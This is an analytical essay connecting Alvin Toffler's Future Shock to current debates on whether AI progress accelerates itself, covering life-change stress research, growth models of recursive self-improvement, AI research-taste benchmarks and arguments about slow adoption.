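# How Alvin Toffler's ideas prefigured debates on the pace of AI progress

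## Toffler's claim that change can outrun people's ability to adapt

Alvin Toffler was an American journalist and futurist who developed his books with his wife, Heidi Toffler. In his 1970 best seller *Future Shock*, he argued that technological change speeds itself up, that people and institutions can absorb only so much of it at a time, and that societies must therefore learn to control its rate. Researchers, companies and governments now dispute the same three points about artificial intelligence (AI): whether AI progress feeds on itself, whether fast deployment harms workers and institutions, and whether anyone can or should set the pace.

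The Tofflers came to the subject as reporters covering Congress. Between 1955 and 1960 the contraceptive pill, commercial jet travel and near-universal television all arrived in the United States, and the couple thought the political system was failing to notice these changes. In the summer of 1965 Alvin Toffler published an article in *Horizon* magazine, "The Future as a Way of Life", in which, by his own account, he coined the term "future shock". But Neil Postman, an American critic of media and education, wrote that he and his colleague Charles Weingartner had used the phrase in an address to the National Council of Teachers of English around the middle of 1963, and that as far as he knew nobody had used it in public before them. Postman did not claim the theory as his own, and he credited Toffler with recognizing a good phrase.

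Toffler modeled the term "future shock" on culture shock, the confusion of a traveler in a country where familiar cues no longer work. Future shock affects people whose own society changes around them. Toffler thought it was worse than culture shock because a traveler can go home. He defined it as the physical and psychological distress that arises when change overloads the body's adaptive systems and a person's capacity to make decisions. His book *Future Shock* sold more than six million copies within five years. He acknowledged using anecdotes and the opinions of well-informed people where he lacked hard data, and he asked readers to take every "will" as "probably".

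### The self-reinforcing loop

Toffler calls this speed-up the "accelerative thrust" and supports it with historical data. Camel caravans averaged eight miles an hour in 6000 B.C., and steam locomotives reached a hundred only in the 1880s. By 1938 aircraft were passing 400, and in the 1960s astronauts circled the earth at 18,000. Output in the rich countries was growing by 4.5 to 5 percent a year, which doubled it about every fifteen years. At that rate, a person who lived to seventy might see output double five times, a thirty-two-fold increase.

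Not all of these series show acceleration in Toffler's stronger sense, which requires the doubling time to shrink. Growth at a steady 5 percent is exponential, but output takes the same number of years to double each time. Toffler asserts that the doubling time was shrinking, but his main example is weak because it compares a period containing a world war and a depression with one of postwar reconstruction. French industrial production rose by 5 percent between 1910 and the Second World War and by about 220 percent between 1948 and 1965.

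Toffler explains the speed-up by arguing that "technology feeds on itself." He divides innovation into three stages: someone has a feasible idea, someone puts it to practical use, and the new technology spreads through society, which he calls diffusion. Technology in wide use then gives people further ideas, and the cycle starts again. If any stage takes less time, the whole cycle speeds up. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and writer on AI, later based his "law of accelerating returns" on a similar loop.

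Toffler cites one study for each gap between the stages. Frank Lynn studied the step from idea to application in twenty major innovations, including frozen food, antibiotics and integrated circuits. He found that the average time from a scientific discovery to a useful technology had fallen by more than 60 percent since the beginning of the twentieth century. Robert B. Young of the Stanford Research Institute studied the step from application to diffusion by measuring how long household appliances took to get from first sale to peak production. The average was thirty-four years for appliances that reached the American market before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, and eight years for those that appeared between 1939 and 1959, such as television and the electric frying pan.

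Twenty innovations and a few kitchen appliances are little evidence for a law of history. Young's comparison, at least as Toffler presents it, is also biased. A researcher in the 1960s could count only appliances that had already peaked, and in the later group those had to be the quick ones. An appliance that went on sale in 1950 and took thirty-four years to peak would have been left out, because it would not have peaked until 1984. Diffusion may well have become faster, but a study of this design would tend to find shorter times to peak even if it had not.

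Toffler's second argument for the loop is mathematical. Every new machine can combine with existing ones, so the number of possible combinations rises exponentially while the number of machines rises one by one. Ten machines can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and an eleventh brings the total to 2,036. His example is the computer, which together with sensors, communications equipment and power sources made space exploration possible. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how many of the combinations are useful or how long engineers need to find them. Finding them depends on knowledge, which Toffler calls the fuel of the engine. He notes that the number of scientific journals and articles was doubling about every fifteen years, and he considers the computer a major force behind the latest rise in the rate of discovery.

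### Why the rate might matter apart from the direction

Toffler worried about these changes because people might not be able to keep up with them. He complained that most research on social change studied its direction and ignored its speed. He held that speed has effects of its own, sometimes larger than those of direction. On this view, even a change that everybody wants can do harm if it comes on top of too many others.

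Toffler's idea extends the sociologist William Ogburn's theory of cultural lag, which held that strain arises when parts of a society change at different speeds, as when factories adopt new machines but the law on industrial accidents stays the same. Toffler added a comparison between the pace of change in people's surroundings as a whole and the limited pace at which they can respond. Future shock grows out of this adaptation lag. A society with Ogburn's problem can try to speed up its slow parts. But if human response has a limit, as Toffler believed, that remedy eventually stops working, and society can only help people cope or slow the change down.

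Toffler also proposed a mechanism by which rapid change overwhelms people. He pictured a life as a stream of situations, each with its own place, people and information. Faster change shortens the situations, so people face more of them in a given time, and each requires attention and choices. More of the situations are also new, which makes experience a poor guide. Each novelty triggers what psychologists call the orientation response, a small physical reaction in which the pupils widen, the heartbeat changes and the muscles tense. If the pressure lasts, the glands release stress hormones. Both reactions use up the body's reserves. Toffler inferred that everyone has an "adaptive range" between too little stimulation and too much, and that future shock sets in above that range.

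He then argued that governments suffered from a collective form of the same condition. He quoted the British social scientist Geoffrey Vickers, who warned that the rate of change was rising without a matching rise in the rate of response, bringing society "nearer the threshold beyond which control is lost". Toffler blamed government planning, which he said looked only a few years ahead, counted little except economic gains, and sent decisions up a hierarchy whose top was too remote and too slow.

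The medical evidence cannot settle this institutional version of the claim, because a legislature can fall behind events even if all its members are healthy. Toffler's own evidence for it is thin. He cites an American urban renewal program that spent more than three billion dollars and reduced the supply of cheap housing, but the example does not show that the speed of change caused the failure.

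### The life-change studies

Toffler called future shock "a real sickness". His best medical evidence came from Thomas Holmes, a psychiatrist at the University of Washington, who suspected that change in general, pleasant or unpleasant, makes people ill. Holmes and his colleague Richard Rahe listed 43 common life events and weighted each by how much readjustment it demands. According to *The social readjustment rating scale* (Wallace, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), they gave marriage an arbitrary value of 500, asked 394 people to rate the other events against it, whether or not the events were welcome, and divided the average ratings by ten to get "life change units". The death of a spouse came to 100 units, a move to a new home to 20 and a vacation to 13. A person's score is the total for all the events they experienced in a given period, such as the past year. Rahe found that a score of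 about 150 was associated with good health over the next twelve months, while people who fell ill had typically scored above 300.

The strongest study in Toffler's account followed some 3,000 men on three cruisers. In August 1967, just before the ships sailed, Rahe and Ransom Arthur, who headed a Navy medical research unit in San Diego, gave the men a questionnaire about the previous year. Six months later, shortly before the ships came home, research teams flew out and went through the medical records. Men in the top tenth for life change had suffered one and a half to two times as much illness as men in the bottom tenth, and men with higher scores tended to have more severe illnesses. Because the men reported their changes before the voyage, an illness on board could not distort their memory of the year.

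In their later review of the field, *Life Change and Illness Studies*, Rahe and Arthur (1976) were more guarded than Toffler. They called the explanations from the early work "simplistic". About 30 percent of the people with very high scores in the first Seattle studies had not fallen ill within the year, and the illnesses predicted in the military studies were minor. They described a series of factors that come between a change and an entry in a medical record: how the person perceives the event, how he copes with it, and whether he reports his symptoms. Reporting affects the Navy result directly, because a ship's medical records count only the men who went to sick bay.

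Later estimates consistently show a modest link between life events and distress or illness. Thoits (2010), in *Stress and Health*, reports correlations of .10 to .35 between the number of negative events in people's lives and their symptoms of distress. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in distress that events account for, which is between 1 and 12 percent. Wallace and colleagues cite a review that puts the share for illness at no more than 9 percent. According to Kiecolt-Glaser and Glaser, in *Behavioral Influences on Immune Function*, correlations with self-reported health are typically in the .30s or lower, and when researchers use objective tests, they find organic disease in only a minority of people.

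These figures are compatible with the more dramatic-sounding Navy finding. *Social Supports and Stress as Predictors of Illness* (McKay, Blake and colleagues, 1985) followed 292 women and 188 men for six months and found a similar ratio. Men with more than average stressful change reported 1.6 times the illness risk of other men, and for women the ratio was 1.8. Stress can raise risk by this much even when it predicts illness very poorly for any one person. *Ten Surprising Facts About Stressful Life Events and Disease Risk* (Cohen, Murphy and Prather, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers interviewed 276 healthy volunteers about stressful events, exposed them to a cold virus and quarantined them. Of the 75 who had been living with a stressful event for a month or more, 37 caught a cold (49 percent), compared with 72 of the other 201 (36 percent). Half of the stressed group stayed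 well, and the correlation between stress and catching a cold was about .12, which accounts for 1.5 percent of the variation in who caught one.

The effect exists, but most people withstand it, which limits Toffler's claim without refuting it. The question of what causes the effect is more damaging, because his theory requires the cause to be change itself. Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer tested this in 1975 with a modified version of the Holmes and Rahe checklist that separated desirable events from undesirable ones. An accumulation of events was associated with depression, anxiety, drinking and traffic accidents, but the relationship held primarily for undesirable events and did not hold for desirable ones. They concluded that an event's stressfulness depends on its quality, and that the amount of change it brings is not enough to make it stressful.

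Most later work agrees with them. Thoits notes that researchers now use "life events" to mean negative events only. Cohen and colleagues report that pleasant events such as marriages and vacations add nothing to a checklist's power to predict health. They also report that weighting each event by how much change it requires predicts health no better than counting the events. This too counts against Toffler, because if adaptation were the burden, events that demand more of it should do more harm. A study by Scully and colleagues, which Wallace and colleagues summarize, offers him some support, since the complete list of events explained more of people's stress symptoms than the undesirable events did alone. But the complete list includes items such as a change in sleeping habits, which may be a symptom of stress rather than a source of it, so this result is weak evidence that welcome change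 makes people ill.

Another difficulty for Toffler's claim is that much stress comes from lasting hardship rather than from change. Thoits reports that chronic strains, such as too little money for the monthly bills, a dangerous neighborhood or the care of a disabled child, correlate with distress and mental disorder at .35 to .46, more strongly than events do. When researchers count events, strains and lifetime traumas together, they can explain 25 to 40 percent of the variation in distress, so stress matters a good deal more than the early checklists suggested.

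Even a strong result from the life-change studies would not have been enough to support Toffler's broader claim. The studies compare people who had more or fewer upheavals in their private lives. Bereavement, divorce and trouble with in-laws are not new problems, and hardly anything on the list is a new technology. Yet Toffler concludes from these findings that faster scientific and social change is tampering with the "biological stability of the human race". Supporting that conclusion would require evidence that faster technological change produces more harmful upheavals, or that people in fast-changing societies are sicker because of the pace of change, and the studies were not designed to show either. His other examples, exhausted soldiers in Burma and dazed survivors of tornadoes in Texas and Kansas, have the same flaw as the checklists because they involve danger and loss as well as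 novelty.

### Slaughter's objection

The medical findings bear on half of Toffler's thesis, but Richard Slaughter, a scholar of futures studies, objected to the way Toffler framed the whole. Looking back over thirty years in *From future shock to social foresight*, he writes that the notion of future shock "never became intellectually respectable", though it gave words to a widespread unease. He argues that Toffler treats change as an outside force, blaming technology and overlooking the organizations with the power to define, develop and market it. The burden of responding then falls on "shocked" individuals, who are told that they must adapt but not whom they might challenge. Slaughter thinks this is disempowering, and he finds Toffler's remedies far more ambitious than the means he offered for carrying them out.

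The objection is mostly fair. Toffler's three-stage loop, in which ideas lead to applications and applications to more ideas, leaves out people's decisions. He does acknowledge those decisions in places. He mentions a research and development industry that "is consciously working to reduce the lag" between discovery and use, and he observes that in the West, which inventions go forward depends on profitability. But he did not build either point into his account of why change accelerates. Slaughter also credits the book with helping to start futures studies as a field, and Toffler's proposals for controlling technology did at least assume that people could control it.

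### Learning machines in *Future Shock*

Toffler discusses AI in only part of one subsection of the book, "The Cyborgs among Us" in chapter 9. The subsection follows his pages on genetic engineering and organ transplants and begins with pacemakers. The chapter catalogs startling things that science might soon deliver, including thinking machines.

Toffler describes W. G. Walter's mechanical "tortoises", which behaved as though they had been conditioned, and the Perceptron, a machine that could learn and even generalize. He reports experiments showing that machines can learn from their mistakes and, in certain limited kinds of learning, outperform human students. He quotes H. D. Block, a professor of applied mathematics at Cornell, who held that a machine can, at least in theory, do any definable task that a human can do. Toffler himself comments that intelligence and creativity do not seem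 to be a human monopoly.

Toffler also tells a story at the skeptics' expense about Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had worked for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, which Toffler took to mean that none ever would. Less than two years later, Richard Greenblatt, a graduate student at MIT, wrote a program that beat Dreyfus, and AI researchers cheered. Toffler uses the episode as one of the chapter's examples of experts underestimating how soon things will happen. Others include the astronomer Simon Newcomb on flying machines and the physicist Ernest Rutherford on atomic energy.

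The joining of people and machines excited Toffler most. He reports a RAND study that asked a panel when a direct link between human brains and computers might arrive. The answers ran from 1990 to "never", with a median of 2020. This forecast was about brain implants, not machines that think for themselves. The book also describes a computer assistant called OLIVER, named after the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, that might relieve overload by handling some of its owner's daily demands.

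Toffler's argument does not depend on learning machines. The acceleration he describes comes from all of technology at once, and the computer contributes by analyzing data and suggesting new ideas to its users. He knew of Block's claim, and in his own theory new ideas keep the loop going. But in his pages on learning machines, he does not ask what would happen to the loop if machines began to have the ideas.

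## Whether technological progress keeps speeding itself up

In 1965, five years before *Future Shock* appeared, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Toffler's accelerative thrust and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns also describe technology that feeds on itself. But such feedback can also produce steady growth, so whether progress speeds up depends on how strong the feedback is.

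### How strong the feedback has to be

Economists often express that strength as a single exponent. Let A stand for the level of technology, and suppose that the pace of discovery depends only on how much technology already exists:

dA/dt = A^φ

The left side is the amount of technology added per unit of time. The exponent φ (phi) is roughly the percentage by which that amount rises when A rises by 1 percent. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as technology improves, so progress continues but slows relative to its level. At exactly 1 the growth rate is constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. Above 1 it rises with A. Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before, so if the first takes four years, the next ones go as follows:

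| φ | Successive doubling times, in years | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 5.7, 8, 11.3 ... | Slowing relative to its level |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 ... | Exponential |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 ... | Infinite after 8 years |

The doubling times in the last row, continued forever as four years, two, one, a half and so on, add up to eight years. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into eight years, at which point A becomes infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, credit the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with first discussing this kind of growth for self-improving AI, in 1985. They add that in finite natural systems, frictions typically slow growth long before the singularity and bend the curve into an S. So φ above 1 can describe only part of history.

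### Toffler's combinations

Taken literally, Toffler's combination argument implies very strong feedback. Ten machines can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the machines roughly quadruples the pairs. If a fixed share of the pairs yielded a new machine each year, φ would be about 2 and the number of machines would become infinite in finite time. Counting groups of any size makes the feedback even stronger, since ten machines can form about a thousand groups and twenty can form about a million.

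No technology has grown as fast as the number of possible combinations for long, so the supply of combinations can't set the pace of progress. If the capacity to build and test them grows slowly, a million untried combinations may be little better than a thousand. Toffler's arithmetic is a good reason to doubt that inventors will run out of things to try, but not a reason to expect them to try things ever faster.

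### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, wrote the loop down as a model of computing. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, since better computers help engineers to design the next ones:

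V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = kW, where k = c₁c₂, which is the φ = 1 case. The solution is W = W₀e^(kt), where W₀ is the starting stock of knowledge. V grows at the same exponential rate.

Kurzweil thought the historical record was steeper than that. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. To match this he added N, the money spent on computation, and assumed that it too grows exponentially, as e^(rt). New knowledge now depends on N times V:

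dW/dt = k·e^(rt)·W, so W = W₀·exp[(k/r)(e^(rt) − 1)]

Growth with one exponential inside another is "double exponential", and its doubling times shrink. (Kurzweil's printed solution simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly, but his starting equations do give the double exponential he claimed.) W still never reaches infinity. Kurzweil acknowledges this, describing his Singularity as a period of growth so steep that it looks vertical to people living through it.

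The weak point in Kurzweil's model is its assumption that spending on computers will keep growing. The technological loop alone gives only steady exponential growth. The extra acceleration comes from spending, which cannot outgrow the economy forever. Later data don't favor the double exponential either. The curve he fitted to the twentieth century implies that computing power per dollar should now be growing about 2.2-fold a year, but Genewein and colleagues put the rate at about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, a doubling every twenty months or so.

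Kurzweil expected progress in each technique to follow an S-curve, with a new technique taking over when the old one levels off, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, objects that the whole series may be the middle of one larger S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when the curves will level off. This is hard to settle from past data, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential.

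Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that both men assume too much. In their view, disputes about AI's future rest largely on beliefs about how history works, which technical expertise cannot settle. They say that choosing a curve in advance builds the conclusion into the model. Their examples include one forecast that was too high and one that was too low. The historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal output, predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent.

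### The intelligence explosion

Toffler and Kurzweil described technology as a whole accelerating, with people doing at least some of the inventing, whereas Good imagined the inventors themselves improving.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the idea widely known. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, including intimate links between people and computers and biological improvement of the human mind, and held that all of them depend on better hardware. He expected the technological means to exist within thirty years, by 2023, and the human era to end shortly afterward. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge also added a social mechanism to Good's technical one: the prize is so large that people will do anything to be first. Fisher and Severini take this seriously as a cause in its own right, since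 belief that such machines are inevitable may drive the race that produces them.

Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is too strong. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, φ could still be below 1 even if machines took over all the research. Progress might jump when they took over and then slow again.

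The most important difference from Toffler is the route the feedback takes. His three-stage loop closes only when a technology has spread through society and given people new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe a much shorter central loop, in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable and more capable systems find better algorithms, with no need for customers. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy, and show that narrow capabilities could accelerate while economic output did not. People in Toffler's account feel the acceleration because it passes through their homes and jobs, but a laboratory could be well into the AI loop before the public had adopted anything.

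The separation isn't complete, because laboratories need money for chips and data. When AI products earn money, companies can buy more computing power for training and experiments. This second loop, much like Toffler's, does pass through public adoption, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower.

### What later writers took from Toffler

Adams, Good and the mathematician John von Neumann described runaway progress before Toffler did. Von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a remark that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958. When Kurzweil traces the history of the term "singularity", he names von Neumann, Good and Vinge. Kurzweil's loop resembles Toffler's, but the resemblance is not evidence that he borrowed the idea.

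Toffler's clearest contribution to this literature is the phrase "future shock". In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later popularized the term "recursive self-improvement", published a scale of "future shock levels" that ranks technologies by how startling they are. The Foresight Institute, an organization concerned with future technologies, invited its readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". According to the forum discussion *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, Level 4 concerns the implications of superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky explained in a mailing-list post that he had meant to measure what people could take in stride rather than what they knew about, but that nearly everyone used the levels to describe what fascinated them. In both uses, the scale grades reactions to ideas about technologies that mostly do not exist yet, whereas Toffler described people suffering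 from changes that had already reached them.

Kurzweil was one of more than one hundred contributors to *After Shock*, a 2020 essay collection for the fiftieth anniversary of *Future Shock*, according to Newswire's *Alvin Toffler's 'Future Shock' Turns 50*. This ties him publicly to Toffler's legacy, but the collection came out nineteen years after his essay, so his contribution cannot show where his law came from.

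### Growth since 1970

Toffler forecast that output in the rich countries would double every fifteen years or faster. At the fifteen-year pace, United States output would now be about thirteen times its 1970 level. By the official national accounts, it is between four and five times that level, which means it has doubled about every 25 years. Growth also disappointed elsewhere, and Fisher and Severini cite research on the slowdown in productivity growth across most industrialized nations in recent decades. Toffler had drawn his growth rates from 1960 to 1968, near the end of the long postwar boom, and assumed they would continue.

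Output is a crude measure of technology, and a country can grow slowly for other reasons, such as an aging population. Research itself gives a more direct test. Fisher and Severini rely on "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, which compared research effort with results in fields including semiconductors, farming and cancer treatment. It suggests that research productivity, the progress that a given amount of effort yields, halves about every thirteen years, so a society would have to double its research effort in that time to keep progress steady. In the growth equation, this means φ is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues agree, and put φ well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

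Progress can continue even as research productivity falls. Computing power per dollar grew exponentially for decades while research productivity in the field declined, because companies kept adding researchers. Toffler repeated the observation that 90 percent of all the scientists who ever lived were then alive, and he treated the growing mass of knowledge as fuel for technological change. But if ideas were getting harder to find, much of that growth in science was going into keeping the pace steady, and progress depended more on adding researchers than on technology feeding on itself.

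The supply of trained people limits how long research effort can keep growing, since no country can go on doubling its scientists every thirteen years. AI could ease that limit, because a country might be able to keep doubling the number of AI systems that do research. If those systems also improve as research advances, progress would increase the research effort that drives it.

### AI research by AI

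People can now measure how well AI systems do research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested what they call experimental research taste, the ability to design experiments and interpret their results. They wrote eight open-ended tasks in AI development, such as selecting training data. On each task, the model proposed experiments and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked through the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

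Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it could reach the same score with less than half the computing time. The uncertainty is wide, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled every 3 months since then.

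A φ above 1 would shorten the doubling time, but one break in a trend is weak evidence for it, and the study does not identify the cause. Better training methods or larger budgets could have the same effect. The models have become much faster at reaching a good result, but their final scores, regardless of computing time, show no such break and have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

The winning ideas also were not new. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the submissions with the existing literature, and it found no new components in any of them. It found none in the human experts' submissions either, which makes the result less damning. A more serious limitation is that the tasks came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring from two models on four tasks, efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically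 significant.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 percent of the time.

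Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what their trend would imply if it held for research at the leading companies. In one existing forecasting model, the probability that improving taste alone would produce a singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that results obtained with one chip and clean scores also hold for far larger and messier projects.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI would have to help for acceleration to sustain itself. In their model, this happens when two effects add up to more than 1: the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones (the earlier φ) and the effect that runs through more capable AI. If the direct effect were 0.3, the effect through AI would have to be more than 0.7.

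They then put rough numbers on the condition, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while research inputs have roughly tripled, so a given percentage increase in research produces about the same percentage increase in efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, after a period in which the index had risen 16 points. That comes to about 9 percent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

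The conclusion is sensitive to its assumptions. One estimate they list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With only that figure changed, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, and the engineers' reported gain exceeds it. Research inputs have probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up, but the companies do not publish the spending figures that would settle the matter. Still, data could answer this question, so Fisher and Severini go too far when they treat the future course of technology as beyond scientific proof.

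Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of the work more than others, which could produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose two processes each account for half the computing cost of building a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's cost to zero, the total would fall only by half, and any further savings would have to come from the other process.

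## Whether fast AI overwhelms society or society slows AI down

Most people who argue about the pace of AI agree with Toffler that people and institutions change slowly, but they disagree about what happens when a technology advances quickly. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse expect AI to advance so fast that governments have too little time to make good decisions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow adoption to hold AI back, because a technology changes little until people learn to use it.

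### A century of technology in a decade

Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that the total mental work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people, because companies train bigger models, find more efficient algorithms and buy more chips. This growth barely affects the world's total research effort while AI does only a small part of it. Once AI does about as much research as people do, the total starts to grow much faster, and they think a century of technological progress would then probably fit into less than ten years.

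This argument can hold even if research productivity keeps falling. Bloom and his co-authors estimated that a given research effort yields half as much every thirteen years. At that rate, keeping up today's pace of progress for a century would require research effort to rise about 200-fold. Fitting that century of progress into a decade would require ten times that effort, or about 2,000 times today's level. For AI systems, that is only eleven doublings. Slow experiments are a harder obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and drug development and high-energy physics to speed up less.

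They show what such a decade would demand by replaying the years since 1925 at ten times the speed. In this replay, astronauts walk on the moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that he and the others would have chosen a much riskier course if they'd had to decide within 24 hours.

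MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up and people do not. If technological change, human thought and negotiation all became ten times faster, history would take the same course in less time. They compare asymmetric acceleration to a century of ordinary technological change during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official timetables also slow society's response. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

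This claim is close to Toffler's argument about governments, which also did not depend on the life-change studies, but it is more modest. Toffler wrote that people were "doomed to a massive adaptational breakdown" unless they learned to control the rate of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not argue that rapid progress would be worse than the usual kind, and they expect AI advisers to help with some of the decisions.

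Lahlou's *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Toffler's *Future Shock* for its warning about accelerating change. Lahlou describes a vicious circle in which AI overloads institutions with information and hard decisions, the overloaded institutions regulate AI badly, and badly regulated AI adds to the load. Lahlou presents no new data, and nobody has measured the whole circle. The most concrete support is Ben Green's research, which Lahlou cites as showing that human oversight of algorithms fails when officials lack the capacity to audit complex systems.

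### Slow adoption as a brake

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies despite their transformative effects. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades because a new capability has to pass through several slow steps first. A company turns it into a product, users learn what it is good for, and employers or lawmakers may have to reorganize the work or change the rules. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks.

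The word "normal" has also drawn criticism. *ai is not normal technology* accepts that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly, but rejects the label for something that might change what it means to be human. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology", and that they never meant "normal" to suggest mundane or predictable.

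They trace their framework to the theory of how innovations spread, not to Toffler, but one part of it reverses his three-stage loop. Toffler thought that fast diffusion speeds up innovation, while Narayanan argues in slides for a World Bank conference that slow adoption limits it. He says AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades.

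Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* mentions that an AI might get around this limit if becoming extremely good at some tasks gave it general skills that carried over to others without much user feedback. The laboratory loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI improves AI, does not need to wait for customers either, though they add that politics and regulation could slow the deployment of what it produces.

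The wait between a technology's invention and its use has been long but has become shorter. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied fifteen technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the wait fell by about 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Like Young's study of household appliances, theirs is limited by when its records end. Records that end in 2003 cannot show a fifty-year wait for a technology invented in the 1970s.

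Generative AI, which produces text and images, has spread quickly by this standard, but people have used it lightly. Narayanan notes that 40 percent of American adults were using it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, and he puts the resulting gain in labor productivity at less than 1 percent. These figures draw on a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. About a year later, in August 2025, they found that about 55 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI and that its share of work hours had risen, though only to 5.7 percent.

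Narayanan and Kapoor sum up their view of such numbers as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors reported using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

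Some of their other examples are less convincing. They point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but took about a year to reach 200 million. The slowdown did not last, since OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. They also report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on a given day. But use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a change in the product removed much of the barrier that habits had seemed to pose.

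Remote work shows how long people can take to adopt a usable technology. In *The Third Wave*, Toffler (1980) predicted that computers would move millions of jobs into the "electronic cottage", the worker's own home. A manager at a Western Electric plant in Illinois told him that 600 to 700 of its 2,000 employees could work from home with existing technology. Almost forty years later, in 2019, the Census Bureau found that only 5.7 percent of American workers did so. In 2021, after the pandemic had forced employers to try it, the figure was 17.9 percent. Organizations had slowed adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but they changed within months once they had to.

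The strongest challenge to the "normal" view concerns AI that improves itself. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. Responding to the essay, he treated self-improvement as the central disagreement and was surprised that it hardly came up. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as regulation. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

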